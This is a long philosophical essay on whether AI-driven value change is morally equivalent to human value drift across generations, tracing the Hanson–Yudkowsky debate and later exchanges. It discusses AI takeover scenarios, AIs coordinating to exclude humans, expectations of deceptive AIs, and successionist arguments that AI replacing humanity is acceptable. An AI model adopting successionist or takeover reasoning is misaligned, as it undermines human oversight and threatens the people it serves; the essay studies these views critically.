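# Whether the Parity Between Human Value Drift and AI Value Change Proves Too Much

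## The parity claim and the two objections to it

Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and philosophers and futurists have long disputed whether AI systems with values unlike ours would only carry that change further. Two cases show the difficulty. In the first, our great-grandchildren hold values that we would find repellent: they have brought back slavery, they think of love for one's own children as a weakness, and they have no interest in music. They acquired these values through schools, markets and fashion over three generations, not through argument. In the second, a civilisation of AI systems runs the world, and its values are exactly as far from ours as the great-grandchildren's are. Both changes happen peacefully, and the older people keep their property and die of natural causes.

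Many people would be sorry about the great-grandchildren but would want to prevent the AI civilisation by almost any means. The economist Robin Hanson, the best-known critic of this double standard, told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that people demand far more conformity of AIs than of their own grandchildren. Mowshowitz agreed that he did demand more, and thought it good to be partial in this way. The exchange comes from one of three recorded conversations that Frank Lantz later paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson's complaint rests on the parity claim, which holds that nothing morally relevant separates AI-driven value change from the drift of values across human generations.

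In this dispute, value drift means change in what people or their successors care about that does not result from reflection they would endorse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, gives a traditional example of change that is not drift. If someone could sit down with Aristotle and explain why no one is by nature another's property, and Aristotle came to agree, then he would have been wrong by his own standards to stand in the way of abolition. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give after full information and careful thought. Hanson and Carlsmith disagree about how much past change counts as drift. Hanson thinks reflective endorsement explains little of the change in values over history, which he attributes mostly to competition, accident and economic change. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified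 the ancient Greeks would be, on reflection, by the present day.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers, or people generally, would want it to have. The stock example is the paperclipper, a powerful agent whose goal, such as making paperclips, is worthless to us. In a later essay of the series, Carlsmith uses the term more generally for an agent that optimises very hard for a goal slightly off the right one, and so may push the universe in a direction no better than random. Whether an agent is a paperclipper in this sense depends on whose values we judge it by, so one can ask whether our own descendants might be paperclippers relative to us.

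The descendants objection grows out of that question. It rests on three claims, each of which looks plausible by itself:

- Alarm: a future ruled by values far from ours is a catastrophe.
- Parity: human drift goes as far as AI would.
- Acceptance: human drift is no catastrophe.

Anyone who accepts two of these claims must reject the third, provided that "far" means the same distance throughout. If values as remote as a misaligned AI's would ruin the future, and our descendants' values will drift just as far, then our descendants will ruin it too. Few people want to say this about their own descendants, so those who raise the objection usually mean it to discredit Alarm.

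Hanson (2025), *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, shows the basis for Parity. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would kill us all. In Hanson's paraphrase, one of their core premises is that knowing a mind came from natural selection, or from training on data, tells us little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. Since natural selection shaped us, the premise would seem to apply to humans in new conditions as well as to machines. Hanson's title poses the suspected consequence as a question.

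A reader of Carlsmith's essay applied the same kind of argument to people who are alive at the same time. If adding powerful beings with different values always made us worse off, then ordinary population growth would be bad for us, since it adds people who do not share our values and shrinks our relative power. The reader doubted that anyone is worse off in a world of 8 billion than in one of 800 million, and concluded that we should reject, or at least revise, an argument against AI with this implication. But the reader granted that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike, stood outside our culture, or banded together against humans. This is a large exception, since people who are alarmed about AI are worried about roughly this sort of AI.

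The any-successor objection runs the other way. Its target is the person who has made peace with human drift and extends the same peace to machines:

- Boundless Acceptance: human drift is acceptable however far it goes.
- Full Parity: nothing relevant separates AI value change from human drift.
- Limit: some AI values would make an unacceptable future.

Boundless Acceptance and Full Parity together imply that AI value change is acceptable however far it goes, even if it produces paperclippers, which contradicts Limit. A commenter under *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* made the objection mockingly, saying that since future human civilisation may not preserve our values anyway, we should be fairly relaxed about being murdered by "SquiggleBots" in the next decade. A reply there on Hanson's behalf said that he pictures AIs that start out somewhat human-like and keep many aspects of us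 even when they have become very strange.

The two objections need different premises, which is easy to miss because both use the word "parity". The descendants objection needs only a claim about how far values will drift, which evidence from history and anthropology could support or undermine. The any-successor objection needs the much stronger claim that no other difference matters either. In her own conversation with Hanson, the AI researcher Katja Grace imagined two agents that behave alike, one of which enjoys what it does while the other has no experience and only tries to make a number go up. She cared about the difference. Someone who shares her view can grant that human values will change as much as any machine's and still reject Full Parity. The two objections also need different premises about acceptance. A person may be content with drift because it has stayed within bounds so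 far, without endorsing Boundless Acceptance.

### Two separate fears

The joke about SquiggleBots is about murder, which is in neither list. Successors might kill us or take what we own. They might also create a future that is worthless by our standards, whether or not they harm anyone alive today. Carlsmith separates these risks when he reconstructs Hanson's complaint. He says people fear future AIs more than future humans for two reasons, both of which Hanson denies. They think AIs are more likely to murder everybody, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and they think AIs are more likely to have values whose pursuit leads to a future of roughly zero value.

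Either can happen without the other. In *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to Earth to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams, and their civilisation might be splendid. Alexander expects that nearly everyone would still fight them, and he thinks this is because of basic rights to life, liberty and property, not because human values are superior. In the reverse case, the great-grandchildren at the start of this section robbed nobody, but what they have made of the world still appals us.

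The remedies differ too. Hanson, again in Lantz's paraphrase, advised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to imagine moving to a foreign country. You would mainly want to know whether it has stable law and respects property, and only secondarily whether its people share your values. Aaronson answered that a Jew deciding whether to move back to Europe in the 1930s would have been unwise to look only at the laws then in force, because law and culture develop together. His example is a reason not to rely on law alone for safety. But even perfect law would not address the other fear, since a society can respect every property right and still fill the galaxy with things we think pointless.

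This matters for what the descendants objection can achieve. Much of the present alarm about AI is mainly alarm about being killed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that argues for stopping the race to superhuman AI, says that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction, with wrong goals as the cause. A reader persuaded by this could accept that in a thousand years human values will have drifted as far as any machine's, and be just as frightened about the next ten. Lantz makes a similar point for Bensinger and colleagues at the end of his paraphrases, where they worry about rocks in front of the canoe while Hanson keeps talking about distant shores. Answering them by parity would require a further premise, that the young are as likely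 to exterminate the old as AIs are to exterminate us, and this does not follow from the drift of values.

### Four positions

Each way of resolving the contradictions has defenders. Hanson tolerates drift in both cases and gives up Alarm. He treats AIs as literal descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he widens "genes" to mean whatever codes for the behaviour of you and your descendants, including culture, and concludes that an instinct to fight one's descendants for their strangeness is a huge evolutionary mistake. Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion with less evolutionary theory. In *Matthew Barnett's Quick Takes*, he argues that even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and, having learned from human data, will largely share our social and moral concepts. He would grant some control of the future to them, just as he would to human children who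 do not share his exact values. Both rely on a forecast that the successors will resemble us. This weakens the any-successor objection but does not answer it, because both would still need to say what follows if the forecast failed.

Others go further and endorse successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Émile P. Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) quotes a definition from Vox's *The People Who Actually Want AI to Replace Humanity* (2026), in which successionists regard AI as our rightful heir and think it wrong even to align it with human values. Alexander's essay gives two examples. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as it can, say on a website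 that they have no affinity for biological humans or even for the structure of the human mind. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that such ideologies will spread because they relieve a painful tension by presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

By Vox's definition, successionists believe that AIs could become our moral superiors. This belief gives them a reason to prefer some successors to others, so successionism does not by itself commit anyone to Boundless Acceptance.

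Torres objects that the label hides a neighbouring group, people who reject replacement by alien machines but want posthumans to take over as transformed versions of ourselves. One way to become posthuman would be as an em, or emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain that can be duplicated and run at different speeds. Torres regards both groups as pro-extinctionist, arguing that biological humans would not last long in a world ruled by either kind of successor. Ems matter to the parity claim because they are both software and people, so they fall on both sides of the usual line between AI and humans.

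One can instead keep Alarm and Parity, drop Acceptance, and fear both human value drift and AI value change. Carlsmith considers the possibility, without asserting it, that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants were paperclippers relative to us. In that case, he says, someone who cares whether the future has value ought to want more control over how values change. On this reading, Parity makes the problem bigger and gives no reason to worry less about AI.

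Hanson told Mowshowitz that steering the evolution of values would take some form of global governance, which humanity has little experience with and which carries enormous dangers. Researchers in the field would call this a singleton, meaning a world order with a single highest decision-making power, whether a government, an AI or a binding agreement. Mowshowitz broadly agreed about the dangers and was prepared to accept them, but because of AI. He was much less worried about human drift.

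That calm is part of the last position, which denies parity. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because he sees something consistent in how humans have adapted over history that he does not expect from machines. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the logical point in *2012 Robin Hanson Comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a post reprinting an early statement of Hanson's view. He wrote that one can call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child", but nobody would conclude that they deserve the policies we have for children. Somebody has to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. A commenter on the post added that human generations have quarrelled over comparatively small things, such as which god to believe in and which enemies one may kill, whereas turning the Earth and its occupants into computing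 hardware would break with all of that.

Hanson responds by asking what would keep human values within bounds. He told Aaronson that to deny parity, you have to believe both that AI would evolve beyond what is reasonable and that our descendants without AI would not, whatever technologies and cultures they developed. The question is especially relevant to ems. Another commenter on Bensinger's post thought ems avoid the problem with AI, since they are copies of human brains and nobody needs to load human values into them. Hanson thinks a world containing only ems would still grow strange, with no obvious limit on how strange it could get.

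## How the dispute began, 2008 to 2012

The dispute over value drift began as a side issue in a late 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated whether a generally intelligent machine could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". MIRI published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single AI from a single team might dominate the world within weeks, or at most a few years, of learning to improve itself. Hanson guessed that this would take more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would expect.

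The speed of the change affects whose values matter. If one AI advances much faster than everyone else, its values determine the future, but if many AIs and people advance together, nobody's values do, and the outcome depends on where competition leads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned in 2004 that unguided evolution might eliminate much of what we care about. Hanson expected the competitive future and seemed untroubled by it, which Yudkowsky found hard to understand.

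### Two visions of heritage

On 9 December 2008 Hanson posted "Two Visions Of Heritage", an attempt to find the core of their disagreement. He wrote that our inheritance from the past is mostly a stock of innovations: the design of cells and bodies, the human mind, and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition produced most of these gradually, and they carry beliefs and values along with techniques. The older layers of the stock grow more slowly, so people rely on newer ones when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Within a century we might leave biological brains behind and become ems. Later we might make AIs by moving the contents of minds into new mental architectures. Hanson expected values to keep changing throughout, and thought our main task was to avoid disasters that would destroy the stock.

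This picture assumes parity, since it treats AI as a late item in a series that started with cells and does not distinguish it from the earlier items. Hanson's economics made the same assumption. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson treated the agents in his analyses as black boxes and assumed they were similar to humans. In another post of 9 December, Hanson answered that economists routinely assume people who live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, so to a first approximation their models cannot distinguish AIs from humans. Yudkowsky replied that the models left out the sharp gains AIs could make by enlarging and redesigning their own minds. He also feared that AIs would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems.

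Hanson presented Yudkowsky's view as a kind of scripture, in which a team of geniuses creates a mind that reinvents everything from raw data, takes over the world and forever loves whatever the team told it to love. If the team chose badly, the universe becomes a "vast random horror". Yudkowsky commented that this did not represent his views "even poorly". Turning to Hanson's own vision, he asked for an example of a change in values that might occur, and whether there were any changes that Hanson would not accept or would regard as an overwhelming disaster.

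Yudkowsky also argued that one would naively expect a future in which very few agents share your values to contain very little that you value. If Hanson disagreed, Yudkowsky wanted to know which good things would come about even though almost nobody valued them for their own sake. If there were none, he argued, Hanson had described a universe empty of value, and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

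The word "naively" marks a gap in the argument, since good things can arise without anyone aiming at them. Natural selection has no aims, yet it produced creatures that love their children. Hanson could have said that competition among future minds would produce something comparable. That forecast would have been open to doubt, but it would have addressed the question.

He replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. For example, he said, ems might be only mildly upset at death when many other recent copies of them were still alive. He could see why, and it did not seem terrible to him.

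Yudkowsky had asked about changes that Hanson would refuse, but Hanson's example is one he could accept. Suppose you learn that a copy of you made this morning will carry on with all your memories except those of the last few hours. After thinking about it, you might well decide that the end of one copy is a smaller loss than death is today. Many people would disagree, because they do not think a copy's survival is their own. But to the extent that reflection supports the em's attitude, the change is not value drift in the sense at issue here.

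Yudkowsky had also asked about Hanson's remark on property. Hanson had written that future people would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few ancients, but would probably enforce limited rights to things like land or sunlight, which would be plenty for the ancients to live on. Yudkowsky wanted to know how a poor majority of AIs would come to reject the first system and what they would be thinking as they did. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it.

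### Yudkowsky's replies

Two days later Yudkowsky replied with *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a list of his positions, mostly without arguments. It describes value drift as something that happens inside a machine. In the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that begins to improve itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable, but some may also alter its goals. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further improvements won't change its goals, and its values are then fixed forever.

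The drift Hanson described continues as long as there are competitors, while the drift Yudkowsky described is brief and has a permanent result. When a human generation goes wrong, its grandchildren still have some chance of changing course. Yudkowsky's machine would have removed that chance. He did not draw this comparison, but it is another reason to reject Full Parity.

The AI Yudkowsky wanted would also have fixed values and keep them through a billion changes to its own design. Its programmers would try to work out the "reflective equilibria" of the whole human species, roughly what people would endorse on reflection, and the AI would adopt whatever had the most coherent support among them. He insisted that these values would not be the programmers' own favourite ideas. He had described such a scheme in 2004 as "coherent extrapolated volition". It allows values to change, but only in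 ways that reflection would support.

Hanson was not persuaded. He granted that wanting an AI to follow such a process might be "a superior love", but said it was still Yudkowsky's own love, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, even though the divider is also acting on a value, fairness. This is a good reply to the charge that he was simply imposing his tastes, but a weaker one to people who never agreed to let anyone divide the pie.

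A reader of the same post asked whether our sense of the good makes sense only at about our present level of power, and whether a nearly unlimited agent acting on it would produce something as monstrous as a paperclipper. If so, even copying our values perfectly would not make the future safe for them.

In "Not Taking Over the World", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in their book, Yudkowsky imagined that someone grants you unlimited power, which you can use with perfect precision and no side effects. He ruled out various excuses for what you do with it, such as that humanity has passed on the torch, or that the AI must become a trading partner because any intelligence will pursue its own interests. He argued that a team that understood consciousness well enough could build an AI that merely gave you things and had no experience or interests of its own. Since the team could therefore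 avoid making a new person, he thought anyone who made one would have to show that doing so was right.

Yudkowsky argued against the idea that AIs are our descendants at all. Having children means creating new people, but he argued that building an AI need not, assuming that its developers have solved the problem of consciousness and can build exactly what they intend. The argument depends heavily on those assumptions, because real developers might create minds with interests by accident. Yudkowsky did concede that a person who left unlimited power unused, for fear of destroying the world with it, would have done the right thing.

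### Gradual drift and sudden drift

The subject returned in October 2010, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He had been its director of research and was still an adviser. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), he took issue with the view that anyone who built an advanced artificial general intelligence, or AGI, without something like a proof of its safety would very probably bring about the end of the human race. He said that he had found no clear argument for this view anywhere, so he assembled one himself from what its supporters had told him:

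- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would be likely to diverge quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
- An AGI that reaches a certain level of intelligence will fairly probably improve itself explosively.
- Such an explosion, unless it starts from a provably friendly design, will probably produce a system that does not respect our right to exist.

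Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the others. He objected to the second because he thought human value was fairly robust. It had always evolved, he argued, already took many forms, and would probably keep evolving together with AGI.

The second premise is his version of the fragility of value, the thesis that a future shaped by values slightly different from ours could lose nearly everything we care about. One reader objected to his wording, and thought the main danger was that most programmers underestimated how hard it was to put roughly human values into a machine, rather than that such values would drift out of control. If so, Goertzel's history is weak evidence, because no human generation has had to write its children's values from scratch. Another difficulty with the appeal to history is that we judge past changes by the values they gave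 us, so it is no surprise that the outcome looks tolerable.

Goertzel agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, and he did not want it to. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself, but he wanted ordinary humans to continue if any wished to. His tolerance therefore had at least one limit, on what AGIs might do to living people, but he set no comparable limit on what they might value.

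Hanson agreed with Goertzel that it was "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. He thought that attempting a world government any time soon to prevent this was the greater risk.

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, replied to Goertzel and Hanson and named their attitude "value deathism". He wrote that people who believe they cannot escape death often persuade themselves that it is good, or that it is an illusion because there is an afterlife. Nesov thought that the two men were similarly confusing whether a change in values can be avoided with whether it is bad. If future agents have different values, they will not shape the future according to ours, whether the change was sudden or gradual. A gradual change is harder to recognise as a loss and easier to excuse as business as usual. Nesov granted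 that the loss might be impossible to avert, but denied that this made it acceptable.

Nesov thus accepted as much parity as Hanson did, but kept Alarm and gave up Acceptance.

Nesov's disagreement with Hanson was narrower than his tone suggests. Hanson's phrase "if not ideal" already admits that something is lost. Hanson was weighing that loss against the dangers of preventing it, and Nesov's point that feasibility does not determine value does not address that tradeoff.

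They also disagreed about the size of the loss, and Nesov's argument does not establish his conclusion. He told a reader that drift makes the future worse almost by definition, since a future not optimised for our values is worse, by our values, than one that is. This is correct, but it is equally true of a future only slightly worse than the best possible one. To show that drift would lose the whole future, Nesov also needed the fragility of value, which Goertzel had denied.

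The same reader objected that Nesov had to say whose values he was measuring by. A future shaped by new values is worse from the old point of view, better from the new one, and optimal from neither. Nesov allowed more variety than his slogan about losing the future implied. He said a singleton could let agents with different or changing preferences live within its domain, as long as this made the whole better, and he would not call that value drift. But someone would have to supervise the changes, and Hanson feared such supervision.

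### Which values drift

Many readers in the thread tried to settle the dispute by distinguishing kinds of value. One thought that the two camps meant different kinds. The values of modern, educated Westerners differ from those of the ancient Greeks, of Confucius and of medieval Islam, but every civilisation so far has shared some deeper values, such as the view that one should not stab a person who has just saved one's life. Hanson and Goertzel seemed to mean the values that differ when they said that values had changed before without disaster, while Yudkowsky seemed to mean the shared ones when he spoke of giving an AI human values.

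If this is right, history supports much less parity than Hanson claimed, because human drift has changed surface values but left the core in place, while an AI might never have had the core. The reader admitted that both kinds of value were too fuzzy to describe precisely. If the core has lasted because human brains stayed much the same, it is only as safe as those brains, and Hanson expected us to replace them.

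Another reader suspected that Goertzel and Hanson imagined AI-driven change as something like the gradual refinement of opinion in a society of similar human brains, and had not pictured powerful minds that do not care about morality at all. The description hardly fits Hanson, who had written about competition, not refinement. It is fairer to Goertzel, who thought it possible, but far from certain, that high intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with the universe and a reluctance to crush other sentient beings.

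Several commenters defended past change as an improvement. One pointed out that his ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest but would, he believed, change their minds if they could see how well loans work in a modern economy. This is a case of reflective endorsement, like Aristotle and slavery, and it does not support changes that our ancestors would reject even with full information. Another commenter accepted that value drift is bad, literally speaking, but said that he wanted future decisions to be made by agents who had seen what the future was actually like and thought about it, so he already wanted his present values to be revised.

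A commenter suggested to one of Nesov's most persistent opponents that the two sides actually agreed, and that one used "change" to mean reflective improvement while the other used it to mean blind change. The opponent disagreed. He had written that the future is not ours to lose, since we will share it with a growing population of others. He compared human values to tastes in music, a collage that changes as people join and leave. He did not believe that careful thought leads everyone towards the same principles, and he wanted values to keep changing as uploaded humans, AIs and even aliens joined our social contract. He did not consider drift without reflective endorsement a loss, so distinguishing drift from reflection could not settle the dispute.

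A commenter challenged Nesov with the example of puberty, telling him that evolution had already killed him once then. The commenter asked whether Nesov was significantly worse off now that he valued sex, and whether he would remove that value if he could. Few adults would. This is a good counterexample to the idea that any unchosen change of values is a disaster. But as with Goertzel's history, the person judging the change already has the values it produced, and a ten-year-old might judge it differently.

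### The comparison with death

Some readers thought the comparison with death was the mistake. One wrote in parody that it would be splendid to be undisputed ruler of the universe, but that he thought this unlikely and did not even try. He asked whether that made him a defeatist too. The parody shows that we often give up on impossible things without deceiving ourselves about their worth. Nesov could accept this, since he objected to calling the loss acceptable, not to recognizing that it was likely.

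Another reader argued that what is possible and what is desirable are less separate than Nesov supposed. On this view, someone whose highest aim is to square the circle should stop trying, and even stop wanting to, on learning that it cannot be done. The argument fits a pastime better than a bereavement, since nobody thinks that parents should stop wishing their dead child were alive because the wish is hopeless.

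The angriest response came from a reader who found it "shocking and terrifying" whenever someone compared changing human values with the death of the universe. He argued that anyone who thinks the two equally bad will accept a greater risk of destroying all life for a better chance of preserving their own values. If every intelligent species reasoned like this, life would be doomed. Even saying publicly that the two are equally bad makes cooperation harder, he added, because people prefer to deal with those who can compromise.

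He also made a logical argument that bears directly on Yudkowsky's 2008 question. Acting on your values does not commit you to wanting others to share them. Some values are better served when others lack them. For example, a person who loves solitude on a mountain has no reason to wish that everyone else loved it. The reader concluded that wanting to spread your values through the universe makes sense only if you expect to rule it.

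The logical point is sound. It shows that the number of people who share our values is a poor measure of how good the future will be, but not that the future will be good. If nobody in a thousand years cares about music, there will probably not be much music, whatever one thinks about propagating values. The practical argument is stronger because it applies even to someone who thinks that drift would be a great loss. It gives that person a reason to bargain with people with other values before risking everything on one value system winning.

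In a separate discussion of Goertzel's post, one reader said he would be troubled if humanity were locked into his present values, which he knew to be inconsistent, and at least as troubled if its values drifted at random. He wanted them to change, guided by the deeper standards that people share for settling conflicts between values. The person he was arguing with asked what would happen if people's deeper standards also conflicted, and whether those standards had a common root. Without one, "what humanity would endorse on reflection" may not pick out a single direction.

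### "Descendants" in place of "AI"

Hanson's fullest early statement of the parity claim was his reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had written about the dangers of an intelligence explosion. The reply came out in a 2013 anthology, and Bensinger reprinted it in *2012 Robin Hanson Comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson argued that Muehlhauser and Salamon had mistaken an old problem for a new one. He started from three long trends: human capacity has grown, its growth has sped up in a few great jumps, and values have changed faster whenever capacity has changed faster. People live at least as long as they used to, so each lifetime now contains more change. The old increasingly share the world with younger people who are more powerful than they are and whose values they dislike.

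Hanson then took a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon warned about machines and replaced its references to AI with "descendants". In the altered passage, our descendants surpass us at manufacturing, science, charisma and strategy, and we have nothing to offer them that they could not produce better themselves. Unless someone specifically programs them to preserve what we value, they may incidentally destroy it and us. Hanson wrote that it hardly matters to the concern whether descendants are machines or "biological meat", because the trouble comes from greater capacity combined with different values.

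The altered passage is much less plausible. Nearly all children spare their parents, though nobody programs them to. A commenter on the reprint made this point, arguing that humans have differed from their ancestors in values but have seldom been both able and willing to exterminate them. If this had been common, the commenter added, strict control of young people's values would presumably be far more popular. If Hanson doubted that AIs would differ from us so much more than children do, the dispute was about facts rather than philosophy.

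Hanson's trends also weaken his own side's case. If values change faster as capacity grows, they will drift more over the next few centuries than in any past period, so it is less reassuring that people have lived with past drift.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AIs to have a transparent design and a clearly definable goal, and wanted progress to slow until researchers knew how to make that goal a good one. Hanson criticized this remedy most sharply, calling it value totalitarianism. He compared its supporters to political totalitarians, who control social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change and will sacrifice economic growth to do it. He said value totalitarians would similarly control everything that bears on values, and would hold back growth in capacity until their control was complete. He wrote that we do teach children values, but are often revolted by the thought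 of indoctrinating them so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they learned.

Hanson qualified the charge in two ways. First, he admitted that the remedy, unlike the problem, does seem to depend on AI, since parents and schools have never had more than modest success in fixing the values of the young. Even with AI, it would work only if transparent designs came early and ran efficiently, and if every team agreed to use good values or the first successful team stopped all the others. Machines therefore differ from children in at least one way that Hanson thought important, because their makers might be able to choose their values. Second, he ended by admitting that value totalitarianism "deserves to be among the range of responses" to future conflicts between generations, which implies that some conflict over values could be bad enough to justify it. A commenter was amused that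 he would recommend keeping an atrocity under consideration.

Hanson did not say what such a conflict would look like. Yudkowsky had asked him in 2008 which changes he would refuse, and the question was still open in 2012. Among his critics, Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed to control the values of machines, and Nesov wanted to end uncontrolled drift altogether. But neither they nor Yudkowsky explained how much control anyone should have over the values of human children, or what should happen if a free and peaceful society began to drift towards values its founders would have hated.

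## The case for tolerating drift in descendants and AIs alike

Hanson's mature case begins with a forecast about humans. In April 2023, when ChatGPT had led many people to think seriously about AI for the first time, he argued on his blog that the default future would not be "aligned" with us even if nobody ever built an AI. He made three assumptions:

- Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
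- Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
- Technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so.

He concluded that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. Many of us might therefore live to meet these descendants, who would be more powerful than we are and in conflict with us.

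Growth has jumped before by as much as the third assumption requires. In Lantz's paraphrase of the 2023 conversations, Hanson says the economy now doubles about every 15 years, while doubling took 1,000 years a few centuries ago and 250,000 years 20,000 years ago. The latest jump made growth nearly seventy times faster. Two jumps are not much to extrapolate from, but they make a third conceivable.

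Hanson then compared this future with the one his readers feared most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He found three main differences. The AI is made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, which he doubted could matter much. It changes much faster, which he thought implausible. And a lone AI is less likely than a whole world to respect the property of obsolete humans. A commenter complained that Hanson had not given enough prominence to this last difference, which is the one that might get us killed. Hanson did admit that even human descendants might not let their elders retire in peace if a decade brought a thousand years of cultural change.

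The weakest step is the inference from fast change to distant values, which holds only if the changes accumulate. Hanson himself describes a case in which they partly reversed. He told Grace that farming replaced the values of foragers with obedience and hierarchy, but that as people grew richer they drifted back towards forager habits at home, such as travel, art and promiscuity. If values follow circumstances like this, rapid growth might move them back and forth within a range. Hanson could fairly answer that nobody has ever lived in the circumstances such growth would create, but his forecast then depends more on how strange those circumstances will be than on how fast values have changed so far.

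### The ladder of abstraction

Hanson asked people why unaligned humans worried them less than unaligned AI. Most presumed that the humans would still share far more of what we value, but he found that they could say little about why. His ladder of abstraction shows how hard it is to say what the humans would need to share.

Lantz's account starts with a fondness for one song. You might not mind if the song disappeared, as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared, as long as they still liked music. You might even give up music if people enjoyed something similarly complex and difficult that allowed for skill and expression. Hanson asked Grace where she would stop, and said it bothered him that no principle settles the question.

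How much values have drifted depends greatly on how generally we describe them. Someone who cares only about hip hop would have found nothing to like in any century before the twentieth, while someone who cares about skilled and expressive performance would have found some in most of those centuries.

Grace replied that the principle is to preserve whatever you do value. Hanson thought this assumed too much self-knowledge. We can infer what people value from what they choose, he said, but the inference is precise only for options close to those they have faced. Nobody has had to choose between a galaxy with music and one with some unnamed successor to music. When he considered such choices himself, he had no strong feelings about them.

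The argument shows that our values are vague at a distance, but vague values can still rule things out. No principle sets how many grains of sand make a heap, yet one grain is not a heap. Grace admitted she was unsure what she fundamentally cared about, but she was fairly sure that a world in which a number in a ledger grew and nothing else happened would lack it. She also didn't need a theory to decide how specific a value to preserve. She was happy for her taste in food to change, but she wanted to keep having food she liked.

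Hanson told Aaronson that laughter, love, law and language exist because they do something useful, so we should expect some version of them to last. This argument doesn't cover values that are mere by-products of evolution. When Hanson asked Grace whether she feared losing any such values, she suggested enjoyment and consciousness. He answered that there is little to say about consciousness, since nobody will ever see physical proof of it. He may be right, but that doesn't show that consciousness will last, and it mattered more to Grace than music did.

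### Which factions to favour

Hanson also has a psychological explanation of why people draw the line between humans and machines. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written in May 2023 after more than a dozen recorded conversations, he argues that people differ mainly in how partial they feel towards humans over AIs. Those who feel more partial tend to think that a human core will keep our descendants within bounds, to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring, and to place less moral value on what AIs experience. Hanson takes the correlation between these opinions as evidence that partiality drives them.

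But opinions often go together because one is a reason for another. Someone who has concluded that AIs will have alien goals has reason to expect deception from them, even without any tribal feeling. Hanson allows that seeing differences can make people partial, as well as the reverse, and the correlation does not show which effect matters more.

Hanson's argument against the partiality itself is more original. He calls a faction fertile if promoting it spreads your genes or your memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another. Your family and your region are fertile factions, but your generation is not, because favouring it over later generations passes nothing on. In his Quillette essay on "mind children", he imagines someone who wants to ban leaving Earth because people in space would one day outnumber those who stayed, and might kill them. A rivalry with people in space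 might make sense once they are there, but before anyone has left, all our lineages are on Earth, and a ban generally favours none of them over the others. Hanson thinks the same is true of the space of possible minds, into which AIs would carry our lineage. In his view, we fear AIs because we have stretched an instinct that suits fertile factions to cover any group that seems very different.

Aaronson objected that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can determine which partialities we ought to have. Hanson replied that fertility could be a moral reason. He would need to say why, since people who use contraception work against natural selection without making any obvious mistake. Love of descendants is also an evolved instinct, so if an evolutionary origin makes our fear of AIs suspect, it should also cast doubt on the loyalty to our lineage that Hanson wants to replace it with.

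Even people who share that loyalty may doubt that AIs belong to the lineage. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, objects that Hanson conflates genes and memes. Culture also spreads between unrelated people, so by a purely cultural standard, an invader who learned your songs would be your descendant.

*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* accepts Hanson's broad sense of "genes" but objects that both he and his opponents treat AIs as either wholly our descendants or not our descendants at all. Its author cares how much of our inheritance they carry, and points out that mothers are choosy about fathers and fathers worry about paternity. AIs whose values came from whatever was easiest to implement would not qualify. The objection is good because it uses Hanson's own evolutionary standard yet gives us a reason to be selective about which AIs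 we make.

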